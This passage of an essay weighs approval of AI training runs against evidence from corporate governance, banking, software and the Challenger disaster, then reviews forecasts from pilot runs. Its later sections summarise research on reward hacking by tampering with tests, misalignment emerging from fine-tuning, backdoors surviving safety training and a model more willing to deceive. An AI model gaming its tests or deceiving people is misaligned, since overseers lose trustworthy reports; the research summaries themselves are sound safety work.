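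Bigger purchases may be better ones, so the researchers also looked at purchases close to the 25% line, where the companies should be much alike apart from the vote. Among purchases priced between 15% and 35% of the buyer's value, the averages were 3% with a vote and 0.8% without. The researchers also combined all four ratios into one score and found a jump at the line, using regression discontinuity. This test rests on few cases, because missing data cut the sample to 249 purchases and the researchers used only the 174 that scored within 25 percentage points of the line. If managers had been adjusting the figures to avoid a vote, purchases would have bunched just under the line, and they did not. This is good causal evidence, at least for purchases near the line.

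Shareholders approved every purchase put to them, so if voting made a difference, it must have done so earlier, by changing what managers were willing to propose. Becht and colleagues think it mainly held down the price. When the target was itself a listed company, buyers near the threshold paid an average of 33% above the market price if they needed a vote and 53% if they did not. But there were few such targets, and the difference was much smaller across the whole sample, so the price explanation is less certain than the effect of voting itself. In a follow-up article, Polo, Becht and Rossi (2019) add that managers and their bankers could usually tell well in advance how shareholders would vote.

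Prudential's failed attempt to buy AIG's Asian life-insurance business in 2010 shows what managers were afraid of. When the insurer announced the purchase, its shares fell 22% relative to the market in two days. Advisers to large investors recommended voting against the deal. Prudential's chief executive tried to get the price down, AIG refused, and the purchase collapsed before any vote.

So an approver who never refuses anything may still be doing a lot of good. This makes a safety body at an AI company hard to judge, since a useless one would have the same record. What teams propose, and which plans they change or drop before applying, might reveal the difference, so a company should record those too. Deterrence also requires a predictable approver. Managers could estimate what shareholders would consider a good price, but a research team can't adjust its plans to suit a safety group if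 nobody knows what the group would refuse.

The choice of threshold also matters, because some are easier to get around than others. When the food company Kraft was bidding for Cadbury in 2010, American rules required a shareholder vote only if the buyer issued a lot of new shares. Kraft's largest shareholder, Warren Buffett, objected to the price. Kraft changed how it would pay and no longer needed a vote. The UK's four ratios were much harder to avoid. A lab that required approval for training runs above a certain amount of computing power would have a problem similar to the American one if teams could split one long run into two short ones.

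Large pretraining runs resemble acquisitions in that they are few and expensive, and executives are keen to go ahead with them. But the differences are larger. The share price reflects what investors expected, not how the purchase turned out, and Becht and colleagues say their results reveal little about the benefit to society, because a lower price for the buyer is a loss for the seller. Shareholders were also protecting their own money, whereas a safety body exists largely to protect outsiders. The proposed acquisition also changed little while shareholders considered it. Two-thirds of the votes took place within a month of the announcement, and most of the others within six months. A company could plan for a month's delay before pretraining, but a model in the middle of RL would have changed by the time the safety body decided.

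In July 2024 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority stopped requiring shareholders to approve large acquisitions and instead required companies to publish more information about them. Large deals with related parties, such as a major shareholder, still need the board's approval and an outside adviser's confirmation that the terms are fair, but other shareholders no longer vote on them. Shareholders must still vote on a few drastic steps, such as leaving the stock exchange. The regulator argued that votes added cost and delay and put British companies at a disadvantage when they bid against others.

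Becht and colleagues' own figures show that the disadvantage was real. In their sample, 16 buyers that needed a vote lost to a rival bidder, and in 14 of those cases the rival did not need one. They read this as a sign that the vote stopped managers from overpaying, while the regulator could read the same cases as lost business, and both may be right. A regulator can decide that the drawbacks of a working rule outweigh its benefits, so the 2024 change is not evidence that approval failed. It will also be hard to see what the UK has lost, because hardly any purchases were blocked before the change.

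This result also may not apply directly to AI. A company is better off losing an overpriced target to a careless rival, but a developer that delays a dangerous run may be no safer if a careless rival goes ahead. Anthropic gave this argument for dropping its pause rule. Approval inside one company protects best against harms that depend on that company, such as an accident on its systems or the theft of its model.

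### When the people in charge have a conflict of interest

In a takeover, managers may simply be mistaken. In a related-party transaction, a company does business with someone who has influence over it, such as its controlling family, and the people who decide may gain at everyone else's expense. Some of these deals are sensible, so banning them all would be too crude. After an accounting scandal at the software company Satyam, India began requiring shareholder approval for larger related-party transactions and barred shareholders connected to the other party from voting.

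*Majority-of-Minority Shareholder Voting Rights Can Reduce Expropriation* (Li, 2022) examined 348 of these votes from the first two years. In 9.77% of them, more than a quarter of the votes cast went against the deal, compared with 0.56% of other resolutions at the same companies. Indian shareholders seem to have been more willing to object than British ones, perhaps because controlling families cared less about a public rebuff or had more to gain from trying to get such deals approved.

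In *Do Greater Shareholder Voting Rights Reduce Expropriation?* (2018), a dissertation, Li tested whether the rule also deterred deals by comparing companies it was likely to affect with companies it was not, before and after it came in. Related-party transactions fell relative to assets at the affected companies, by an amount Li describes as economically significant, and the effect was strongest for financial transactions. The deals that remained at these companies were associated with higher profits than before, which suggests that the vote removed more bad deals than good ones. Share prices had risen on news that the rule was likely to pass. The comparison supports a causal conclusion if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. That assumption is reasonable, but it is a weaker basis for the conclusion than the sharp threshold in the UK.

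Later research suggests that voting alone may not explain the Indian result. *Related Party Transactions, Family Firms, and Regulation* (Singh and Kumar, 2024) studied 1,938 companies that reported such deals between 2011 and 2022, and found that reforms in 2018 had more effect than those of 2013 and 2015, which had introduced independent approval. The 2018 reforms required fuller disclosure and widened the definition of a related party to include members of the controlling group with at least 20% of the shares. This is a comparison over time and other things changed too, but a vote plausibly does little if the most worrying deals fall outside the definition. The paper also warns that companies leave some deals unreported, so part of any fall in reported deals could be concealment. A lab that required approval for every "major" training run would have both problems, because somebody has to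 define "major" and the teams doing the work supply the facts.

The applicant also chooses how to present the facts to the approver, so a safety group should not rely only on the research team's own report. It could ask for the raw test results or have someone else repeat a few of the tests.

From 2004, China required companies to get minority shareholders' approval for certain proposals, including sales of new shares. According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2016), one study found that the rule deterred share sales that would have reduced the company's value but not those that would have raised it. As in the UK, the rule worked mostly by discouraging companies from making proposals, and its effect was stronger where mutual funds owned more of the shares. The researchers judged whether a proposal was good or bad by how the share price reacted, so the finding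 depends on investors being right.

Jin and Wu studied the same rule and found that companies under it became slower to adjust their investment when profits changed and lost some of the value that came from opportunities to grow. They attribute this to tighter limits on raising money. In their view, the underlying problem was that the rule moved decisions to people who had less of the relevant information.

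The two Chinese findings can both be true, because a vote may remove bad proposals and still leave a company less able to act when circumstances change. For AI, the second effect is probably more important than the first during RL, when a team adjusts its plans from week to week. It matters less before a big pretraining run, which takes months to prepare anyway. The Indian evidence is most relevant where the person proposing a step would personally gain from it, for example through a bonus tied to a launch date. However, neither country's companies were managing a technology whose risks were unknown to everyone, so the results are better evidence about incentives than about a reviewer's ability to spot a new danger.

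### Risk officers in banks

Bank losses are closer to the danger that worries AI developers, because a bank can profit for years from a decision that eventually ruins it. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied whether powerful risk managers make such losses less likely. They built an index for about 70 large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. It included whether the chief risk officer was an executive, whether they were among the five best-paid people at the bank, how their pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

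Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk, meaning exposure to rare but very large losses, by the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored higher on the index before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

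This evidence is correlational. The researchers controlled for many differences between banks, but a cautious board may both hire a strong risk officer and avoid risky loans, in which case the officer would get credit for the board's caution. The index also measures the officer's standing over a year and can't separate the effect of a power to refuse from the effects of advice, monitoring or attending the right meetings. Even so, junior reviewers are often reluctant to say no, and a reviewer's pay is a reasonable sign of whether a bank's leaders take that reviewer seriously.

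The study would be hard to repeat at AI companies, which have no daily price for catastrophic risk and have had far fewer bad years to learn from. For training runs, the bank evidence mainly supports having a senior person follow the risks continuously. It gives weaker support to a veto at any particular checkpoint.

### Approval of software changes

The strongest evidence against routine approval comes from ordinary software. The 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps Report*, by the Google-owned research programme DORA, surveyed just under 1,000 people who work with software. Those in organisations where a senior manager or an outside committee had to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the group of low performers. The report also found no evidence that such approval leads to fewer failed changes, which is the usual argument for it.

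The figure of 2.6 comes from a survey that relies on people's own accounts and cannot establish cause. DORA graded performance on how often teams released changes, how quickly a change reached users, how fast teams recovered from failures and how many changes failed. Waiting for a committee makes a team slower by definition, so part of the link between approval and poor performance follows from how performance was measured. Organisations may also adopt strict approval because their fragile systems have failed so often. The finding about failed changes is more informative, because the committees exist to prevent failures.

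DORA's explanation is that slow approval encourages teams to save up their changes and release them together. Large releases are harder to test, and their failures are harder to diagnose. DORA recommends that colleagues review each other's changes as they work, with automated tests to catch common faults. It also found that people who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group, so the problem may be slow or unclear approval more than approval itself.

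Fine-tuning resembles this kind of work. Labs do it often, in small steps, and can usually go back to an earlier saved model. If every run needed a committee's permission, teams would have good reason to put more changes into each one, which would make it harder for testers to tell which change had made a model worse. The comparison with software doesn't hold for large pretraining runs, which are rare, or for any run in which the model can act on outside systems. Restoring an earlier model doesn't retrieve data that an agent has already sent to strangers.

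### How approval became routine at NASA

Approval in advance can fail even in spaceflight, which seems ideal for it because launches are rare and expensive and nobody can undo an explosion. Before every space shuttle flight, NASA held readiness reviews at four levels, from the contractors who built the parts up to headquarters. Challenger launched on 28 January 1986 after passing these reviews. It broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

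The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, traced it to a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber O-rings were meant to keep hot gas from escaping. Engineers had first found damage to an O-ring in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight. The design did not allow for any damage, but the shuttle had returned safely, and as more flights came back with damaged rings, reviewers came to treat some damage as normal. In 1982 NASA formally listed the joint as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and flights continued.

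In July 1985, after worse damage, NASA placed a launch constraint on the joint, which was supposed to block every flight until engineers had solved the problem or a manager had formally waived the constraint. The manager of the booster project waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last. The commission found that the senior officials who gave final approval knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. One person could therefore keep the rule from ever stopping a flight, even though NASA had several layers of sign-off.

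A short run of successes is weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle had returned safely from all 24 flights before the Challenger disaster, but even if every launch had carried a 4% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. AI developers also have a short record of releases without a catastrophe. Their record is even less informative because it covers weaker models than the next one, whereas the shuttle was roughly the same machine from one flight to the next.

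In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules and had gradually come to believe that the damage was acceptable. She called this process the normalization of deviance. If she is right, requiring another approval would not have helped, because the additional reviewer would have read the same reassuring reports. NASA's reviews still took as much effort as before, but they became less likely to catch this particular danger.

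One accident cannot show how well approval works in general, because investigators already know the outcome and nobody can count the disasters that the same reviews may have prevented. But the accident is a more relevant warning for large training runs than the financial studies are, since the decisions are few and costly, there is a schedule to keep, and the evidence is usually incomplete. A company can guard against NASA's failure by giving every waiver an expiry date and showing the final approver all the earlier ones. It can also ask whether an exception that seemed reasonable last time would seem reasonable to someone seeing it for the first time.

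The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F (12°C) because cold made the O-rings less flexible. The forecast was far colder. NASA officials challenged the engineers' patchy evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers and approved the launch. The engineers had been put in the position of having to prove that the flight was unsafe, and they could not. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, so patchy evidence becomes a reason to wait.

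## Can small runs predict what a large run will produce?

Before pretraining starts, there is no model to test, so a safety case for a large run has to rely on a forecast. Labs base that forecast on pilot runs at smaller scales, which can predict the large model's average error on text well, its abilities less reliably, and its misbehaviour only in narrow settings.

### Scaling laws for loss

A language model learns by guessing the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its loss measures how badly it guesses. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers average this over a large amount of text. A model with a loss of 2 typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%, which is e^−2.

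Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to their final losses:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because the next word is not always predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters cuts the size term by 21%, and doubling the data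 cuts the data term by 18%.

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024, *Chinchilla Scaling*) tried to reproduce the fit from 240 of the original results, which they recovered from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. Their fit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. They found that the original team's software had stopped before reaching the best fit, which the original team confirmed. They also found that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the published version even worse. The original error margins were far too narrow, since margins that tight would have required about 600,000 training runs.

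Suppose that Heron, the invented model, has 1 trillion parameters and trains on 50 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, so this comes to 3 × 10^26, the same size of run as before. The two fits predict:

- **Published constants:** 1.6900 + 0.0338 + 0.0600 = 1.784
- **Epoch AI's constants:** 1.8172 + 0.0323 + 0.0203 = 1.870

The forecasts differ by about 5%. In terms of probability, Heron would typically give the right token 16.8% under the published fit and 15.4% under the corrected one. That sounds like close agreement, but most of the loss is the floor E, which no amount of training removes. It is more useful to ask how much Heron would improve on Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The published fit predicts that the loss would fall by 0.153, and the corrected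 fit predicts 0.104. So the flawed fit promises about half as much improvement again. (Rounding isn't to blame here, since the unrounded original constants give Heron a loss of 1.779, slightly further from Epoch AI's figure.)

Neither number is a realistic forecast for a 2026 model, because the constants depend on the training data and methods, and a lab would fit its own. Both are also long extrapolations, since Heron has more than 60 times as many parameters as the largest model behind the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that very small models pointed to a different trend from larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on runs it had not been fitted to and found that its forecasts got worse as the gap in computing power grew. A scaling law can still be a good guide to designing a run, even if it predicts the result less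 well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) checked the formula's advice on dividing a budget between parameters and data, and confirmed it under various disturbances.

### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

A lab with consistent methods can predict a large run much more accurately than the Heron example suggests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company forecast GPT-4's final loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data, from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The actual loss was very close to the forecast. OpenAI did not use partial results from the run, but it made the forecast shortly after the run had started, so a reviewer deciding whether to start the run would not have had it.

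OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve the short programming problems in HumanEval, using models trained with at most one thousandth of the computing power. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. OpenAI showed the accuracy in a chart but gave no error figure.

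OpenAI's method needs a pass rate that researchers can measure in small models, so it covered only problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts. The excluded problems matter more to a safety reviewer, who is mainly worried about things that the pilot models cannot do at all. OpenAI admitted that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Larger models had scored worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted the wrong direction.

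### Why a smooth fall in loss can bring a sudden ability

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. According to the paper, researchers cannot predict such an ability just by extrapolating from smaller models. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these apparent jumps in ability were a "mirage" created by how researchers measured performance.

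If a task has 20 steps that must all be right, and a model gets each step right independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^20.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A researcher who records only completed tasks sees almost nothing and then a leap. One who records single steps sees steady progress.

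Scoring does not explain every jump. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers, however the answers are scored. The task is artificial, but pilot models usually have fewer layers than the model they stand in for. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that finer scoring smooths some jumps but not others. In some experiments, for example, runs that differ only in their random starting point split into two groups, one that gains the ability and one that doesn't. A lab usually trains its largest model only once, so it cannot tell how typical that run was.

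For approval, I'd expect the dispute to matter less than its heat suggests.

Real harm often depends on completing the whole task, since a cyberattack with 20 steps achieves little if the nineteenth fails. Schaeffer and colleagues offer practical help, because a lab can measure success on single steps in its pilot models and extrapolate from those results. But small errors in the forecast for each step compound over the whole task. If the forecast success rate for each step is 95% and the true rate could be anywhere from 93% to 97%, the chance of completing all 20 steps could be anywhere from 23% to 54%.

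### How often forecasts of ability hold

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed only noise or no trend. The pattern could also change with the details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, performance followed a clean trend in one team's experiment and went up and down in another's. The two teams had formatted the questions differently, among other things.

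Lourie and colleagues based the 39% on other people's results, many of them from models with at most a billion parameters, so it is not the chance that a frontier lab's forecast will be right. They also accept that better methods may fix some of the problem. One fix is to keep the pretraining data the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of the field, reports that loss then corresponds closely to ability, even if the model's design changes. A reviewer should ask whether the large run will use the same data mixture as the pilot runs, because the pilot results are much weaker evidence if it won't.

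Predictions also become less reliable as the gap in computing power between the small and large runs grows. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used models trained with less computing power to predict how often the one trained with the most would solve benchmark problems. The forecasts were useful when the smaller runs used at least about a hundredth of the largest run's computing power, and unreliable when they used less. Predicting whether a new ability will appear at all is harder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a method by Snell and colleagues that does this from small models alone, but only for models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

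A lab can also learn from models it did not train. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) compared about 100 public models and found that a few underlying factors explained most of their scores. Model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned computing power into those factors. When plotted against the factors, several abilities thought to appear suddenly followed a smooth S-shaped curve, and simpler tests predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. These results are encouraging and the method costs little, but it works best for a model that resembles its predecessors, and a lab may be asking for approval precisely because its next model will be different.

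Benchmark scores don't directly measure how much harm a model could enable. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a formula that would use a model's benchmark scores to predict how much the model helps people do something harmful. Researchers would fit the formula to experiments with human volunteers on older models, and run new experiments as spot checks or when the forecast passed a set limit. This would save months of work per model, but it remains a proposal, and it requires the new model's benchmark scores, which nobody has before the training run.

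### Forecasts for reinforcement learning

RL has a shorter record. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a curve that would predict its results. They settled on an S-shape, given here with the letters changed to avoid confusion with the pretraining formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

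R is the share of problems the model solves after C GPU-hours of RL. It starts at R₀ and approaches a ceiling, R_max. C_mid is the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half its total gain, and k sets how steeply the curve rises.

Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, they fitted the curve to 16,000 hours and extended it to 45,000. They estimated from three repeated runs that the ceiling has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. They also found that a method that looks better in a short run can end up worse in a long one, so a reviewer shouldn't rely on a simple ranking of pilot results.

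These forecasts are good, but their target is fairly easy. Each one predicts the later part of a run from the earlier part, on the same model, so the lab must already have started the run. The test problems were mathematics questions held back from the training set, so the results are weak evidence of what the model might do with new tools. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that extrapolation was highly reliable up to twice the computing power in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning, which are closer to the skills a cyberattack needs. The curves had matched the data used to fit them almost perfectly, so a close fit on the pilot runs doesn't prove that the forecast is good. OpenAI's decision to gather evidence from smaller runs before its largest one in 2026 makes sense, but it matters a great deal how much larger that run is than the smaller ones.

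### Forecasting misbehaviour

A reviewer also needs to know what the model will tend to do. One well-studied problem is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the tests that check its code. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict when hacking would take over an RL run, meaning the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts were hacks.

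They fitted a simulator to 10 runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. For each training problem, the simulator tracks the probability that the model will answer correctly, hack or do something else, and how each batch of attempts changes those probabilities. They then simulated eight training plans for a model with 4 billion parameters and compared the results with 10 real runs of each plan. The typical error in the predicted onset of hacking was 11.3%. Estimating the onset from five real runs of the same plan gave an error of 23.5%, because repeated runs varied so much. The simulator also helped them find an ordering of the training problems that delayed the onset by 96.6%.

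This result is impressive, and evidence like it could make approval before an RL run worthwhile. But the experiments covered only two known loopholes in short programming problems, and the detector could recognise both. A frontier model working with real tools may find a loophole that nobody has listed, and the simulator would have no category for it.

Fine-tuning poses a different forecasting problem, because training on a narrow flaw can make a model misbehave much more widely. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on given data will increase a particular fault, such as flattery or deception. Leading models that just read a sample of the data and guessed did little better than chance. The researchers' own system has an AI auditor inspect the data, then combines the auditor's ratings with past results.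 It scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was right about 70% of the time on a balanced set of cases.

A system that was right 70% of the time on both harmful and harmless cases would not be accurate enough for sign-off. In tests by Chen and colleagues, about 22% of cases went wrong. At that rate, out of 100 proposed fine-tuning runs, the system would catch 15 of the 22 bad ones but also flag 23 of the 78 good ones, so most of its alarms would be false. It could still help a team decide which data to inspect more closely. Chen and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, used multiple-choice questions as the measure, and left pretraining and RL for later work.

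Two other studies show that a small pilot run can look safe even when the same training would harm a larger model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned 13 models on insecure code and measured how far their general behaviour deteriorated. The effect was close to zero in the smallest models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and strongest above 200 billion. Size explained less than half of the variation, and one mid-sized model even improved, so the pattern is only a tendency. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) repeatedly trained models on answers they had given when the prompt included an extra cue. The smallest model became slightly less willing to help with harmful requests, while the largest, with 32 billion parameters, became far more willing, with increases of 64% and 65% on two benchmarks.

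Canale (2026) points out in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* that researchers have no general scaling law for alignment, and that some faults get worse as models grow while others improve. He measures whether the effort needed to reduce each fault to a fixed level grows faster or slower than the model. In Qwen models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the effort needed to correct false answers barely changed with size, while the results for flattery were inconclusive. A backdoor (hidden behaviour that a secret phrase sets off) survived general safety training at four of the five sizes.

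Canale also proves that, under certain assumptions, small models will make the problem look better than it is. Suppose, for example, that a small model has 100 faults of a common kind, which grow with the square root of size, and one fault of a rare kind, which grows with size to the power 1.2. It has 101 faults in total, and a model ten times larger has about 332. Extending that trend to a model 10,000 times the size of the first gives about 11,800 faults. The true number would be about 73,100, because the rare kind, which accounted for few of the faults in the two smaller models, would have overtaken the common kind.

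### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy relied on this kind of forecast. Its tests had to give warning before a model became dangerous, with a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* says that the company at the time tested a new model once it reached four times the compute of the last one tested. If a model barely passed, the next test would therefore come at four times its compute, and the danger should not arise before six times.

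In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. Its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions", so it had used observation and rough estimates. It judged the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

Anthropic was probably right about the immediate risk. An employee who had worked on the policy wrote in a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that the tests had significantly underestimated the models, but that the models were too far from the thresholds for this to matter. That argument holds only while the models remain far from the thresholds. If better prompting is worth a doubling of compute, then combining it with a fourfold increase in training compute is equivalent to an eightfold increase, which exceeds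 the sixfold buffer. The method by Snell and colleagues, published the same year, could predict the abilities of models trained with only up to four times as much compute.

The assumption of smooth progress has since become harder to rely on. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports from the company's August Risk Report that the jump in performance to Model 2, an unreleased model, was not the same as the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. In February, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported a change in behaviour: Opus 4.6 seemed more willing than earlier models to deceive others when told to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly. These uneven changes make the size of the last step a poor guide to the next, though they don't prove that abilities jump suddenly with scale, since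 training methods changed too.

### What a reviewer can know before the run

The forecasts described above cover very different distances. They measured different things, so the rows below are only roughly comparable.

| What researchers forecast | How far beyond the evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss (OpenAI) | 10,000 times the compute | Very close |
| GPT-4's success on most HumanEval problems (OpenAI) | 1,000 times the compute | Close, except on the easiest group |
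| Success on benchmark problems (*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*) | About 100 times the compute | Useful, then unreliable |
| Whether a new ability appears (Snell and colleagues) | Up to 4 times the compute | Works within this range |
| Success at mathematics during RL (Khatri and colleagues) | 2 to 3 times the compute | Close; ceiling varies by ±0.02 |
| When reward hacking takes over (Deng and colleagues) | About 7 times the parameters | 11.3% typical error |
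| Whether fine-tuning causes a fault (Chen and colleagues) | From weaker models to stronger ones | About 70% right |

Forecasts of loss extrapolate furthest from small runs, but loss matters least for safety. Before Heron's pretraining, a reviewer could expect a good estimate of its loss and a fair estimate of its scores on tasks the pilot models sometimes complete. The reviewer could not rule out an ability that none of the pilot models has, or a fault that appears only in large models. A pretraining forecast also would not cover what RL and new tools add later.

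Checks during the run can close part of this gap, because each saved model is a new starting point for a forecast. Suppose Heron's largest pilot run used 1% of the full run's computing power, and forecasts of new abilities are reliable up to a fourfold increase in computing power. The pilot's forecast then covers the run only until it is 4% complete. Testing a saved model at that point extends the forecast to 16%, a second test at 16% extends it to 64%, and a third at 64% covers the rest. In a 90-day run, those tests would fall on about days 4, 14 and 58. Evenly spaced checks would be too far apart early in the run, when the total computing power used multiplies fastest.

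Saved models are imperfect evidence because engineers lower the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of data changes the model, towards the end of a run. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model saved partway through a long run therefore has a higher loss than one whose training was planned to end at that point. Testers could allow for this by briefly training a copy of the saved model at a lower learning rate before testing it.

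Researchers have also made early attempts to forecast when an ability will appear during a run. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) looked for signs inside the model that precede an ability, fixed its forecasting rule in advance, and then tested it on 10 new runs of a kind not used to develop the rule. In all 10, the ability appeared within the predicted interval. However, a method that works only about three times in four could still succeed 10 times in a row, and nobody has shown that this one works on frontier models.

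Whatever method a lab uses, it should write down its forecast before the run, with a range for each important test. OpenAI said in 2023 that it hoped this would become common practice. A reviewer can then agree in advance that the run will pause if a result falls outside the range, until someone explains it. The reviewer can also check how often the team's earlier ranges were wrong.

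## Should pilot runs and large pretraining runs need approval?

A reviewer needs pilot runs to forecast a large run, so a lab that made pilots wait for approval would delay its own evidence. Pilots are also cheap. Heron, the invented model, needs 90 days on its cluster, and a pilot with 1% of the computation would occupy the same cluster for less than a day. That would cost $2 million to $3 million at the price given earlier for a cluster of 100,000 chips, and most pilots are far smaller.

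If a committee took two weeks over each pilot, researchers would spend much longer waiting for approval than running the pilots. They would probably save up changes and test them together, as DORA thinks software teams do.

### Which pilots are risky

Ordinary pilots carry little risk because they produce weak models, but a pilot can start from a powerful one. Suppose a team trains a copy of its company's best model for one more day on new data. The run uses no more computing power than other pilots, but it may produce the most capable model the company has. An approver should therefore consider the starting model as well as the size of the run.

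Pilot runs of new training methods also deserve review. The lab fitted its scaling laws to the old method, so it can't predict how capable even a small model will be. The new method may also be worth stealing. If it makes training ten times as efficient, a thief with a tenth of the lab's computing power could build an equally good model. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, warns that outsiders could steal a company's algorithmic innovations and misuse them even if the company never builds a dangerous model.

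A quick check, which might take a day, would be enough for these pilots. Someone outside the team could confirm that the run is on a secure cluster with no outside connections, and that testers will examine the new model before anyone else uses it. The lab could let all its other pilots go ahead without this check and log them.

People who want to slow AI down in general have another reason to restrict pilots, since labs use small experiments to find improvements. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends pauses by a single company and says the company could stop only its frontier training runs or also stop small-scale capabilities research. The choice seems to matter a lot. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled a six-week delay to one pretraining run while research continues. The delay postponed dangerous capabilities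 by a median of only two to three days in his model, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

However, approving pilots one at a time would be a clumsy way to slow research. A limit on the total computing budget would be simpler. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a law could require companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside users and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors could check these shares without judging individual experiments.

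### Why stop before pretraining?

Training Heron creates weights that the company has to guard even if it never uses the model. Westover argues that when a company gets close to a model too dangerous to deploy, a thief can steal the model or its recipe and deploy it anyway. He thinks AI companies' current security would not stop a determined state. He also considers the argument that a company might do better to continue until its models can help secure its systems, and pause then. That may be right, but the company would have to guard more valuable weights before its security improved.

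It is also harder to reject a model once it is finished. If the company decides against Heron before pretraining, it gives up a plan. After pretraining, it has spent perhaps $1 billion, customers may be waiting, and a rival may be about to release something similar. The model is just as dangerous, but executives now have much stronger reasons to find it acceptable.

Most company frameworks require action when tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work less well than expected. For an AI company, the braking distance is the time it takes to notice the danger and put safeguards in place. Suppose a lab tests its models every two months, needs three weeks to analyse the results and four more months to improve its security. A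 model could be past the danger threshold for almost seven months before its security is good enough. Halting training in the meantime wouldn't protect the weights that already exist.

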